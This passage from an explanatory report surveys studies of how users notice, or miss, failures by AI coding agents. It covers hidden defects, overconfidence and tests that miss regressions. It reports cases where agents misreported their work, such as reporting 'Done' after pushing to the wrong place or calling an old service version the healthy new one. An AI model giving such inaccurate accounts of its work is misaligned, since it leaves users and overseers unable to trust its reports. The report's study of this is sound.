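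### What people notice and what they miss

Users judge much better when a failure is visible. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed its checks. People readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Many ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

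Expertise helps users judge individual pieces of work. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged the AI's effect on their speed, but they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Users can also recognize some drawbacks of a tool they like. In *(Im)Paired Programming (2026)*, people realized that they understood their code less well with an agent than with a chatbot, but still preferred the agent.

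The evidence that practice improves judgment is weaker. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research (2026)* cites work in which developers adjusted their trust by repeatedly verifying a tool's output. But this works only if they keep verifying, and several of Dissanayake's interviewees checked less after a run of successes. An obvious failure could reverse this. One interviewee became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

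Automated tests reveal more failures, but only the ones they cover. *SWE-Gate (2026)* checked 644 code changes that had passed the tests for the problem they were meant to fix, and 221 of them (34%) broke some other requirement.

In cases that Yang and colleagues collected, users noticed some failures quickly. One agent said a plugin would start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it. Another said it had fixed a missing database table, but the same error appeared when the user restarted the server. A third reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from six to 14, and the user immediately asked how. Each failure either interrupted the user's next step or contradicted something the user already knew.

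Other failures leave everything looking normal. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its work to the wrong place and reported "Done". The user noticed the mistake only because the original page still showed a conflict. Another agent reported that a new version of a service was running and healthy, but the healthy version was the old one. Security flaws can stay hidden even longer. *Waypoint (2026)* cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet rated their code as more secure.

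Users are even less likely to notice a small change in how often an agent fails or how long it takes, because such a change shows up only over many runs.
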